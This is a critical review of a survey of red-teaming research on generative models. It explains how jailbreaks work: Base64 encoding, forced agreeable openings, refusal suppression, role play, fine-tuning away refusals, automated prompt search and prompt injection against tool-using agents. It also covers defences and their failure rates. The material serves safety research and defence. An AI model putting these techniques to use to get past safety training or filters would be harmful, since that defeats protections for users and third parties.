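# "Against The Achilles' Heel": Lin et al.'s survey of red teaming for generative models

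## What the survey covers and how it was made

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2025), by Lin, Mu and colleagues, surveys research on red teaming for generative models, which are AI models that produce text or images. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failures. Most of the survey covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the ways people get them to comply with requests they should refuse. Shorter parts cover models that take images as well as text, and agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account.

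Nine of the twelve authors list LibrAI, a company in Abu Dhabi, among their affiliations, and seven list MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the same city. The other affiliations are Tsinghua University, the Harbin Institute of Technology, Monash University, the University of Melbourne and the software company Oracle. The group posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 31 March 2024 and a revision on 26 November 2024. Among other things, the revision added work on algorithms for training models on human preferences and on defences that alter a model's internal workings, as well as another research group's table of seven attacks against six defences. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in February 2025, in volume 82, pages 687 to 775.

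Lin and colleagues argued that earlier surveys covered few attacks, grouped them coarsely, and gave no single view of risks, attacks, benchmarks and defences. They also found little in those surveys on newer topics such as attacks through images or over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it looks dangerous). *Against The Achilles’ Heel* covers the whole sequence, from deciding what counts as harm to defending against attacks and measuring the result. It also proposes sorting attacks into four families by the model ability or access they exploit, and describing automated red teaming as a search problem. It devotes about twenty pages to attacks, nine to defences, and only three to agents and other applications.

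### Training and access

The survey bases its classification of attacks on the order of a language model's training stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of writing from the tokens before it. The probability the model assigns to a text of tokens x₁, …, xₙ is the product of p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. To write, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. After pretraining alone, a model does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

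In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses, so it learns to do what a user asks, including tasks with several conditions.

Safety training then teaches the language model to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest method, developers add training examples that pair unsafe requests with refusals. In a more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same question. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual aim is an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, but these goals can conflict because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request is harmful.

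No stage of training erases the one before it. Lin and colleagues write that later training often overrides a model's tendency to complete a passage, but that this foundation persists and can interfere. Most of their classification depends on that premise. If safety training sits on top of older habits, an attacker can look for inputs that trigger an older habit without triggering a refusal.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and perhaps training data, and can compute exactly how a change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs through the provider's interface and read the outputs. They can still use white-box methods in a transfer attack, developing the attack on an open model and hoping it also works on the closed one.

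Some models fit neither case exactly. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on their own data, which changed the weights without letting customers see them. Researchers used this kind of service to undo safety training, and the survey groups those attacks with the ones on open models. Models called "open" also differ in what their developers release. An open-weight release includes only the weights, which are all an attacker needs to alter the model, while a fully open-source release also includes the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

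### Attack, jailbreak, injection, red teaming

Lin and colleagues try to separate four terms that recur in this literature. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input so that the model gives a wrong or undesirable output, classically a wrong classification. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. They call the difference subtle and base it on the attacker's aim, which is to cause an error in an adversarial attack and to break safety rules in a jailbreak. They also distinguish the two by timing, since adversarial attacks can happen during training or use, while jailbreaks typically happen during use.

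Prompt injection is hostile text in a model's input that diverts the model from its task. The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. For example, an assistant that summarises web pages might process a page with a hidden line telling it to send the user's contacts to an outside address. The user, who asked for nothing improper, is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker.

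These definitions overlap because each picks out a different feature. "Jailbreak" refers to a result, "prompt injection" to a route, and "red teaming" to a purpose. Red teaming can use all the other methods. Suppose an optimiser finds a string of odd characters, someone plants it in a document, and it makes a model write forbidden text. The string would be an adversarial attack, a prompt injection and a jailbreak at once. If the developer planted it as a test, it would also be red teaming.

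The survey defines red teaming fairly strictly, as a controlled process, typically run by a model's developers, that probes the model for harmful behaviour and so helps to mitigate it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used a similar definition: a "structured testing effort", often in a controlled environment and together with developers. Much of the work the survey reviews does not fit this definition. Some of the attacks come from a public prompt-hacking contest and others from jailbreak prompts that researchers collected in the wild, and developers controlled neither. In practice, the survey uses "red teaming" for the whole study of how to attack generative models.

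That looseness is common in the field. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red teaming. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some teams were made up of hand-picked specialists, others of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and in some cases language models did the attacking. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

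These differences affect what a team finds. Testers short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder kinds could stay untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, though one released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Every exercise uncovered problems, including behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

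Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is a useful umbrella term but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They could judge only what companies had disclosed, so undisclosed practice may be better. Still, their evidence suggests that the survey's definition describes an ideal more than actual practice. The claim that a model "passed red teaming" means little unless the reader knows who tested it, for how long, with what access and for which harms.

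### Five ways to sort risks

The last of those conditions, which harms, has a literature of its own. Lin and colleagues find five ways of sorting risks in it.

The most practical way to choose risk categories is to start from the usage policies of AI companies. Qi and colleagues (2023) drew eleven categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and wrote harmful instructions for each. Such a list is easy to justify to the company concerned, but it omits any risk the company chose to leave out of its policy.

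Others sort by type of harm. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) used six broad areas, and later benchmarks used five or eight. Lin and colleagues object that these lists are incomplete and that their categories often overlap. They prefer the three-tier scheme from the dataset *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), which expands on Weidinger's. It divides 5 risk areas into 12 types of harm, and these into 61 specific harms. The tiers let a tester report a single figure for a broad area and still trace a failure to a narrow kind of request. Lin and colleagues call the scheme one of the most detailed to date and say it covers most risks in other work. Four of them also wrote *Do-Not-Answer*, so they are partly judging their own work.

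Classifications by target group risks according to who is harmed. One distinguishes risks to the user, the model and third parties, while another lists five roles, from model provider to outside groups. Classifications by domain cover a single field, such as science, copyright or the work of agents in finance and medicine. Other researchers classify risks by scenario. Sun and colleagues (2023) define eight safety scenarios, including "Crimes and Illegal Activities", and two other researchers use the settings of life, study and work.

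One request can fall under all five. For example, a user might ask for a message that looks as if it came from a bank and asks a pensioner for a password. A usage policy would prohibit this as an illegal use. By type of harm, it could count as fraud or as a violation of privacy, depending on how the scheme draws the line. The target is a third party, since the pensioner isn't using the model. The domain is finance, and the scenario is crime. All of these labels are valid, but two benchmarks that both contain the request may report it under headings that nobody can match up. In that case, a model's score on "privacy" in one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on "privacy" in another.

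None of the five schemes records whether people agree that an output is harmful. Feffer and colleagues sorted their 104 papers by this question. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition and seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if the output is unacceptable in any context, as with leaked private data. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and 2 with neither. The split is rough, and they say that real risks lie on a spectrum, but it draws attention to how researchers choose their tests. A request for bomb-making instructions is a standard test, although related information is on Wikipedia. Researchers use it because developers say their models should refuse it, so any answer proves that the safeguard is brittle. More than half of the attack examples that Lin and colleagues print use some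 form of this request. These examples work well enough to show that safeguards fail, but they are much less useful for judging how much harm a failure would do.

### The papers behind the survey

Lin and colleagues write that they surveyed 129 papers, but the seventeen bars in their chart of papers by month, which run from February 2022 to March 2024, add up to 288. The "Full Paper List" in the appendix has about 269 entries, including a few duplicates. About 137 of these are attack papers and 68 are defence papers. Lin and colleagues do not explain the 129 or why the three totals differ. The 129 might be the number of papers they discuss at some length, or an early count of the attack papers alone.

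The chart also stops eleven months before the journal published the article. Lin et al. did update the text, which discusses "circuit breakers", a defence from mid-2024 that interrupts harmful answers by redirecting the model's internal representations. But they left that paper out of the "full" list, which had hardly changed since the first preprint. The list also places Feffer and colleagues' paper under "Attack", though it reviews other people's practice and presents no new attack. In the journal version, at least five different works, including *Do-Not-Answer*, are cited as "Wang et al. (2023)" because the letters that usually distinguish such references are missing. The November preprint has the letters, so it is the better version for tracing a claim to its source.

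A more serious gap is that Lin and colleagues do not name the databases they searched, the keywords they used or their rule for including a paper. By contrast, Feffer and colleagues report that they searched arXiv, Google Scholar, OpenReview, the ACL Anthology and the ACM Digital Library for "red-teaming", "ai red-teaming", "jailbreak" and "llm jailbreak", then followed references from the papers they found. They also added papers they already knew, so nobody could reproduce their set exactly.

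Lin and colleagues describe their work as one of the most comprehensive views of attacks and risks. It is broad, but without a protocol, readers cannot check whether it is complete. If a kind of attack is missing, they cannot tell whether researchers had not studied it or the authors had not found it. The proportions are also doubtful. The survey includes twice as many attack papers as defence papers, which may reflect the field or what twelve people interested in attacks tended to collect. The steep rise in the monthly chart, from 2 papers in January 2023 to 57 in February 2024, probably follows a real boom. The fall to 31 in March 2024 may only mean that the authors stopped collecting, since they posted the first version on the last day of that month.

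This is less of a problem for the classification of attacks, because a few good examples are enough to show that a family of attacks exists. A larger or more systematic sample would mainly test whether some attacks fit none of the four families.

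## How the survey classifies attacks

Lin and colleagues argue that the tricks people use to jailbreak chatbots all exploit abilities that models acquire in training, even tricks as different as writing a request in code, giving the chatbot a part in a play, and pasting a row of equals signs into the prompt. Developers can't solve the problem by removing these abilities, because they want most of them. A model that couldn't continue a text, follow unusual instructions or read Catalan would be a worse assistant.

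Lin and colleagues object that earlier surveys classified attacks by surface features, which give little guidance for later work. Their scheme has four families with three subtypes each. Completion compliance, instruction indirection and generalization glide each correspond to an ability of the model, while the fourth, model manipulation, depends on what the attacker can access.

### The four families

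Completion compliance exploits the tendency to continue a text, which models acquire in pretraining. Affirmative suffixes make an answer look as if it had already begun with a yes. In context switching, a separator or a change of subject makes earlier instructions look finished. In-context learning attacks fill the prompt with examples for the model to continue, such as earlier harmful answers. Safety training does not remove this tendency. Refusals usually come at the start of an answer, and few texts agree to a request and then turn it down, so a refusal is improbable once the preceding tokens include an agreement. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) cites a hypothesis that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which would explain why a small change to the prompt can be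 enough to prevent a refusal.

Instruction indirection exploits the ability to follow complicated requests, which models gain through instruction tuning. Input euphemisms replace alarming words with indirect ones, output constraints demand a style or task that leaves little room for a refusal, and virtual simulation puts the request inside a story or an imaginary computer program. The model has to detect a harmful purpose while meeting several conditions, and instruction tuning rewarded it for meeting conditions. Safety training examples also cover some tasks better than others. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2023) in which models handled the same dangerous texts less safely when asked to summarise or translate than when asked to answer open questions.

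Generalization glide attacks exploit a model's ability to generalize to kinds of input that its safety training barely covers. The subtypes are languages (requests in a language with little training data), ciphers (requests in codes or distorted spelling) and personification (role play, or persuasion and pressure of the kind that works on people). A model can answer in Slovenian with knowledge it learned mostly from English, but good safety data in smaller languages is scarce. Translating the English data helps only partly. In a study the survey reports, Deng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on translated safety data and lowered its rate of unsafe answers from 0.8 to 0.6, but its usefulness score also fell from 0.45 to 0.35.

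Model manipulation attacks change the model or its settings, so they need no clever wording. Decoding manipulation changes the settings that control how a model picks its tokens, activation manipulation alters the values it computes on the way to an answer, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Safety training does not prevent these attacks because it teaches a model to refuse in its normal state, which the attacker changes. For example, the developers of many open models had done safety training only for the default decoding settings. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo refusals without hurting general performance, and even ordinary, harmless instruction data can weaken them. This family fits the central claim badly because the weakness is access to the model. Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them, whatever the model is able to do.

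### Two reasons why safety training fails

Lin and colleagues credit *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, with the idea that attacks exploit a model's ordinary abilities. That paper proposed two reasons why attacks succeed. In "competing objectives", a prompt makes refusing conflict with something that other parts of training strongly reward. In "mismatched generalization", a request is unlike anything in the safety data, but the model learned enough from its much larger pretraining data to answer it, and does so without the safeguards.

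Wei and colleagues argue that the competition is built into training itself. Their example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based. In simplified form, its training maximises

R − βD + γL

where R is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model has drifted from its earlier version, L measures how well it still predicts pretraining text, and β and γ are weights. Refusing a harmful request counts only through R. The other two terms hold the model to its older habits, even where those conflict with refusing. A larger model with more data would have the same conflict.

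The survey divides competing objectives by which older objective overrides safety. In completion compliance it is continuing the text, and in instruction indirection it is following instructions. Generalization glide corresponds to mismatched generalization. Model manipulation has no counterpart in *Jailbroken* because Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who could use only the chat interface.

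Lin and colleagues ran no experiments of their own on these causes, so their central claim depends heavily on those in *Jailbroken*. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in red teaming, applied about thirty attacks to models of early 2023, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests (seven) when the prompt required an agreeable opening, and 6% (two) when it required a neutral greeting. Rules forbidding the usual phrases of refusal ("refusal suppression") worked on 25% of requests, and the opposite rules worked on none. The comparisons suggest that the content of the instruction mattered, and not just the presence of extra text, but the numbers are small.

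The best evidence for mismatched generalization is a difference between two models. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 could read the code and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, and 91% of its outputs were unclear because it mostly couldn't follow the code. The weakness came with the ability to read Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't block a request written in a code it can't read. They could not inspect either model's training and called their confirmation indirect. Their two explanations are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, builds its tests on mismatched generalization.

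The two schemes match only loosely. Wei and colleagues put synonyms, unusual output formats and the splitting of a sensitive word into pieces under mismatched generalization, but the survey puts all three under instruction indirection. The survey counts role play as generalization glide, while Wei and colleagues explain "DAN", a popular prompt that casts the model as a character without rules, by competing objectives. Languages and ciphers fit mismatched generalization well, but personification may not belong with them.

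### Attacks with more than one home

The survey also classifies PAIR inconsistently. In this method, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it. The table of attack families puts PAIR under activation manipulation, but the list of automated methods describes it as a method that searches for prompts. The table is mistaken, because PAIR needs only the target model's replies and doesn't manipulate its activations. The error probably comes from a stray sentence about automatic prompt rewriting at the end of the passage on activations.

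Other conflicts involve attacks that fit both families. The survey's text cites HouYi, a tool for attacking applications built on language models, as an example of context switching, while its list of automated methods places HouYi under instruction indirection. Both labels are right, because HouYi assembles prompts from modules, some of which, Lin and colleagues explain elsewhere, serve context switching and others instruction indirection. Refusal suppression was also reclassified. The first preprint presented an example of it as an affirmative suffix, but the revision moved the example to another family, and the revised table lists refusal suppression under output constraints, within instruction indirection. According to Wei and colleagues, the attack relies first on the model's ability to follow instructions, which makes the usual openings of a refusal unlikely, and then on its tendency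 to continue an answer it has begun. The survey also describes one attack from *Jailbroken*, a classification task in the JSON data format, under both families.

Apart from PAIR, the conflicts show that an attack can exploit several weaknesses, while the survey's tables usually list it in only one place. Lin and colleagues say that attackers often start with completion compliance and add other techniques. In *Jailbroken*, an attack that combined an agreeable opening, refusal suppression and Base64 worked on 56% of the requests to GPT-4, while the best of the three alone worked on 34%. A longer combination worked on 94%.

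People who improvise attacks combine them too. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack a small Italian language model. They sorted the techniques in the students' 1,364 conversations into seven families, such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, and most conversations needed several labels. The family counts total 2,296, even though 110 conversations used no technique. A study of one class and one small model can't establish how common combinations are elsewhere, but allowing only one label per conversation would have left out much of what these students did.

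The survey's scheme still works if readers treat the families as weaknesses rather than as categories for sorting attacks. But because an attack can combine techniques, any count of attacks per family is nearly meaningless. Combined attacks also complicate defence, because fixing each technique separately may not stop them when they are used together. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tests this hypothesis. The distinctions between types still seem to matter inside the model. Work presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2025 found that probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a jailbreak will succeed, transfer poorly from one type of attack to another.

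### Images and tools

Lin and colleagues call their classification more fundamental than earlier ones and say it can extend to other modalities, such as images, but they don't use it when they discuss those modalities. They sort attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, by whether the attacker alters the text, the image or both. They mostly discuss attacks on models that generate pictures from a description by the filter the attacker evades, which may check the words of the request or the finished picture. They sort attacks on applications that use tools by the component under attack: the developer's standing instructions, the documents and results returned to the model, or the tools themselves.

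The families would have covered some of these attacks. A request written inside a picture works much like a cipher, and researchers have tried refusal suppression on vision-language models as well. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks for models with several kinds of input, applies competing objectives and mismatched generalization to both text and images. Images may widen the mismatch. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that developers can collect pretraining data from the web but must produce most safety data by hand, so each new kind of input tends to add more ability than protection. The survey reports that the open model LLaVA-1.5 typically refused a malicious question paired with an unrelated picture but answered far more often when the picture matched the question. The researchers behind this finding suggested that the matching picture activated the component that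 links vision to language, which had received no safety training.

Images also bring a weakness that none of the four families describes. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, whereas swapping one text token for another is a jump whose effect is hard to predict. A white-box attacker can therefore spread tiny changes across a picture to push the output in a chosen direction, and a person may see no difference. Such an attack exploits oversensitivity, which isn't really an ability, so Peláez-González and colleagues add a category, "adversarial robustness", to the two from *Jailbroken*. The new category also includes the strings of odd characters that optimisation programs find for text models, which Lin and colleagues treat mainly as products of automated search.

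A model that can use tools can cause harm directly. Somebody has to act on a chatbot's harmful answer, but an agent's output can itself send an email or move money. In the survey's example, a language model may treat a command that deletes database records as safe code, and an application that runs the command unchecked can lose its data. This can happen without a jailbreak, because the model's safety training covered harmful text, not the consequences of commands in a particular system. Tools also give attackers more openings for prompt injection. When several agents work together, a faulty one can mislead the others, and a compromised planner tends to lead the agents that carry out its plans into unsafe actions.

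Sorting attacks on an application by component is sensible because it shows a developer where hostile text can enter, which a list of the model's abilities cannot do. But it leaves the survey with three or four classifications, and the one by ability covers only attacks on language models.

### Later classifications

Peláez-González and colleagues later tried to draw firmer boundaries by defining each weakness as a region of the training data. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful answers overlap, mismatched generalization where the pretraining data covers a region but the safety data does not, and poor robustness where the safety data is too sparse. Attacks that combine these weaknesses go into a "mixed attacks" category. Even so, they place PAIR under competing objectives but TAP, a similar method that explores several rewritings in a branching search, under robustness.

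Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026), in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, were more systematic. They collected 43 methods from 36 papers, and all three labelled every method independently against written definitions before settling their disagreements. They distinguish four weaknesses:

- out-of-distribution input, which training covered poorly;
- implicit patterns, meaning human habits that the model learned, such as deferring to authority;
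- attention dilution, in which long or distracting text draws processing away from the harmful part;
- prefix dependency, in which the model builds on what it has already written without going back to check it.

About 30 of the 43 methods received more than one of these labels. Zhou and colleagues leave out image attacks because these target components that text-only models lack, but they expect their framework to extend to image attacks. Independent labelling clearly improves on the survey, which describes no procedure for placing attacks. The definitions are still hard to apply strictly because they rely on quantities, such as a model's capacity to reflect on its own output, that Zhou and colleagues concede nobody can yet measure directly.

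The three schemes agree on some attacks and disagree on others:

| Attack | Lin and colleagues | Peláez-González and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtPrompt (draws sensitive words as pictures made of characters) | Generalization glide | Mismatched generalization | Out-of-distribution input |
| DeepInception (nests stories within stories) | Instruction indirection | Competing objectives | Attention dilution |
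| Persona modulation (assigns the model a character) | Generalization glide | Competing objectives | Implicit patterns, attention dilution |
| PAIR (rewrites prompts automatically) | Model manipulation | Competing objectives | Implicit patterns, attention dilution |

All three works say ArtPrompt succeeds because safety training did not cover that kind of input. They give different explanations for why fiction and role play work, and none of their experiments shows which explanation is correct.

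A classification can be useful before that is settled. Giarrusso and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to detect jailbreak attempts in 91 of their successful jailbreak conversations. It caught 65.9% without their list of techniques and 78.0% with it. All 91 were attacks, so the test could not show whether the list also made GPT-5 flag more harmless conversations.

A taxonomy for a benchmark has to meet stricter requirements. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* for MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems. They argue that without a taxonomy, a benchmark's makers can't justify including one attack and leaving out another, and well-known styles of jailbreak crowd out rarer ones. If categories overlap, two organisations may classify the same prompt differently and then be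 unable to compare their results. Maple and colleagues therefore require every prompt to fall into exactly one category.

That rule doesn't conflict with the multiple labels of Zhou and colleagues, who classify attack methods rather than individual prompts. A method such as PAIR can produce thousands of prompts that work in different ways. Maple and colleagues classify each finished prompt separately and treat composite prompts as a separate type. Their taxonomy also excludes multi-turn conversations, tampering with training, hostile text from outside sources and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering, so it leaves out model manipulation and parts of personification.

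The survey's families could not support a benchmark of this kind because the survey gives no rule for classifying a prompt that exploits two abilities. Two testers could put refusal suppression in different families, and each could cite a version of the survey in support. The families would work better as a checklist for seeing whether a set of attacks leaves any ability untested.

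## Automated red teaming as search, and the defences reviewed

Inventing attacks by hand is slow, so many researchers write programs that produce prompts, try them on a model and keep the ones that work. Lin and colleagues call such a program a searcher and argue that every searcher has three parts: a state space, a search goal and a search operation.

### The parts of a searcher

The survey explains the three parts of a search by analogy with depth-first search, which explores a graph (a set of nodes joined by links) by following one path as far as it leads, then backing up and trying another. The state space is the set of all nodes, the goal is to find a node with some property, and the operation is the step to the next node.

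Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a tester wants to find questions that make its chat assistant give a different period. The state space is every question a customer could type. The search goal is an answer that gets the period wrong. The search operation turns one question into the next one to try, such as by rewording it or adding a detail. The tester might ask how long customers have to return a kettle, get the right answer, and then ask again about a kettle bought as a gift in the January sale.

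Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of state space. Some searchers change the whole prompt, while others look only for a suffix, an ending that causes a failure when added to many different requests. For the shop, a suffix would be one sentence that spoils the answer to any question about returns. Eight of the 20 searchers in the survey's table start from templates, prompts that have worked before. The tester could similarly reuse old customer complaints, changing only the product.

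The analogy is loose because depth-first search only has to check whether a node has the right property, while many searchers have to compare two failed attempts to see which came closer. The answer "You have 30 days", for example, is simply correct and gives the tester no hint about what to try next.

A proxy goal, an easier target pursued in place of the failure itself, can supply that hint. Suppose the tester notices that the assistant's mistakes often come in answers that open with "Yes, of course". A program can look for questions that make this opening more probable. If it can read the model's probabilities, it can score each change to a question without checking the rest of the answer. But some of the questions it finds will be useless, because the assistant will correctly reply "Yes, of course, you have 30 days". The program will also miss mistakes that open differently, such as telling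 a customer on day 20 that it is too late.

Six of the 20 searchers have direct goals. Eight aim for instruction indirection, mostly by making the prompt more complicated, and four aim for an agreeable opening.

### What each choice costs

A direct goal depends on the accuracy of the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. A judge has biases from its training data, and a searcher can drift towards attacks that exploit them. If the shop's judge flags any number of days other than 30, the search will collect correct answers that also mention a five-day wait for the money. Larger judges are usually more accurate but slower, and the judge has to assess every attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also found automated judges unreliable, and checked all their attacks by hand.

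Proxy goals narrow the search, but they may not correspond to real failures. Lin and colleagues warn that how closely a prompt's complexity is linked to its success varies considerably between models.

Lin and colleagues see a similar trade-off between manual and automated testing. Automated testing works at scale but tends to produce similar attacks, while people find more varied ones but search unsystematically. Some automated methods are designed to reduce this repetition. Casper and colleagues (2023), for example, trained a model to write attacks and penalised it for prompts that resembled one another. Lin and colleagues suggest using known strategies to direct a search towards neglected areas, then studying the attacks it finds for new strategies.

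The survey gives no figures comparing human and automated red teaming, but Nasr and colleagues do. They ran an online contest with over 500 participants and tested an automated search on some of the same tasks. The search succeeded on 69% of those tasks, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. This is good evidence that automated testing alone misses weaknesses, but weaker evidence about any single tester, since hundreds of people were competing with one program.

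### Search operations and the limits of the framework

The operations fall into a few kinds:

- Gradient-guided methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the wording would bring the output closer to the goal.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write prompts and rewards it when they work.
- Evolutionary methods keep the better prompts from each round, then combine and vary them.
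- Rewriting by a model means asking a language model to revise a prompt in the light of earlier attempts.
- Composition joins pieces of existing templates.

Separating the parts makes untried combinations easy to see. None of the 20 searchers has a proxy goal from generalization glide, the family that includes ciphers and role play. Lin and colleagues propose combining such goals with existing operations, but they tested none of these combinations, and the framework gives no reason to expect one to work better than another. Some combinations may be untried for good reason. For example, a gradient-guided operation needs a score that changes smoothly, so it can't use a judge that returns only yes or no.

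The survey also divides operations into "continuous" and "discrete", which fits some methods poorly. It classifies the best-known gradient method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), as continuous, although GCG replaces whole tokens and uses gradients only to choose candidates. It also classifies reinforcement learning as continuous, although the continuous changes are to the attacking model's weights and the prompts are still discrete text. Dividing methods by whether they need the target's weights or only its replies would be more useful to a tester.

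The survey wrongly says that AutoDAN-I, a suffix searcher, tries to "minimize the likelihood of generating target harmful statements". AutoDAN-I tries to maximise that likelihood, as the survey's next lines imply when they describe a search for suffixes that make the model agree. It does so by minimising the loss, which falls as the target text becomes more probable. The error is in both the November 2024 preprint and the journal version. Taken literally, the sentence describes a defence like RPO, which the survey also reviews. RPO uses a similar search to find a suffix that makes harmful answers less likely.

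### Defences during training

The earliest defence is to filter harmful text out of the pretraining data. Developers can also keep the text and mark it as toxic, so that the model learns to distinguish it from other text.

After pretraining, developers add examples of refusals to a model's fine-tuning data, and they may not need many. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that a Llama model became notably safer when such examples made up about 3% of that data. The survey doesn't give the size of the gain. Its example of over-refusal comes from the same paper. The refusal examples must also be varied, or the model won't refuse in unfamiliar cases. Ge and colleagues (2023) therefore trained one model to write unsafe requests while another learned to refuse them.

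Adversarial training makes that contest the training objective. The survey describes it in words and credits it to Madry's 2017 work. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is the right output, δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make. E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the change that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In the shop example, x is a question about returns, y is "30 days" and δ is a rewording. The developer finds the rewording that misleads the assistant most, trains the assistant to answer it correctly, and repeats this as the assistant changes.

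Adversarial training searches for attacks inside the training loop, so the defence can only be as good as the search. That search is much easier for images than for text, where GCG needs about 256,000 queries to optimise one short suffix, by Nasr and colleagues' figures. They argue from earlier work on images that training on a fixed list of known attacks fails, and that meaningful robustness has come only from searching for new attacks during training. Even then, that robustness covered only the kinds of attack in the search.

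Lin and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalises to unfamiliar inputs better than plain fine-tuning. Collecting human judgements is expensive, so some developers have a model compare answers against written rules, often called a constitution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) simplifies the process further by dropping the separate reward model and training on the preferences directly, but several studies found that its results generalise less well. Dai and colleagues (2023) addressed the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training the model to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, with a penalty that grows when the model exceeds the limit.

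Representation methods work inside the model. They include circuit breakers, which interrupt harmful answers, and unlearning, which trains the model to be worse at predicting harmful text.

### Defences during use

Prompting is the defence that takes the fewest resources because it doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can add a reminder about responsible behaviour, include examples of refusals, or instruct the model to identify the purpose of a request before answering. The extra text slows the model down, and attackers may exploit any unsafe examples in the prompt.

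Guardrail classifiers are separate models that check the input, the output or both. Inan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama model to classify prompts using a list of risks, and it adapted well to other lists. Ensembles use several models to produce or choose an answer. One combined eight commercial models and another had models debate, but Lin and colleagues consider ensembles too costly for most practical uses.

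Input perturbation works against suffix searchers because the odd strings they produce are fragile. SmoothLLM makes small random changes to the input, which cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. Erase-and-check deletes tokens one at a time and runs a safety filter on what remains, since a harmful request is easier to recognise without the attached nonsense. These methods do little against attacks in ordinary prose, which don't depend on an exact string.

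Lin and colleagues see a trade-off between training-time and inference-time defences. Training-time defences recognise subtle and multi-step attacks better, but they can damage the model's ordinary abilities, which is known as the "alignment tax". Inference-time defences, which work while the model is in use, are easier to add and change, but they cause delays and are weaker against complex attacks. The survey makes this comparison in general terms and does not test both groups against the same attacks. Later results support the claim that inference-time defences are more flexible much better than the claim that they are weaker.

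### Later tests of the defences

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one and using far more computing power than most earlier tests. Most of the defences had near-zero reported attack success rates, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. The survey covers two of them, one from each side of its trade-off. RPO, a prompting defence, failed in 96% to 98% of cases, and circuit breakers, a training defence, failed in all of them. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

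These tests show that a determined attacker can get through, but they don't measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power and gave their search access to the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider often can't see. They still recommend filters as one part of a larger defence.

Anthropic has the most thoroughly tested filters since the survey. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, using synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in an area. They invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more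 than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

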